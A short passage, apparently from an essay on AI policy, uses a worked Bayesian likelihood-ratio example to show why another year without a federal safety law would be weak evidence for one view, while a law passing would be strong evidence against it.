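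Each of these events is less likely than another year without a federal safety law, because most attempts to change policy fail. Such a year would fit the second view best but would be only weak evidence for it. Suppose the chance of no strong law in 2027 is 95 percent under the second view and 70 percent under a rival view. If none passes, the odds favouring the second view over the rival rise by a factor of only about 1.4 (0.95 ÷ 0.70), whereas if one passes, they fall by a factor of six (0.30 ÷ 0.05).
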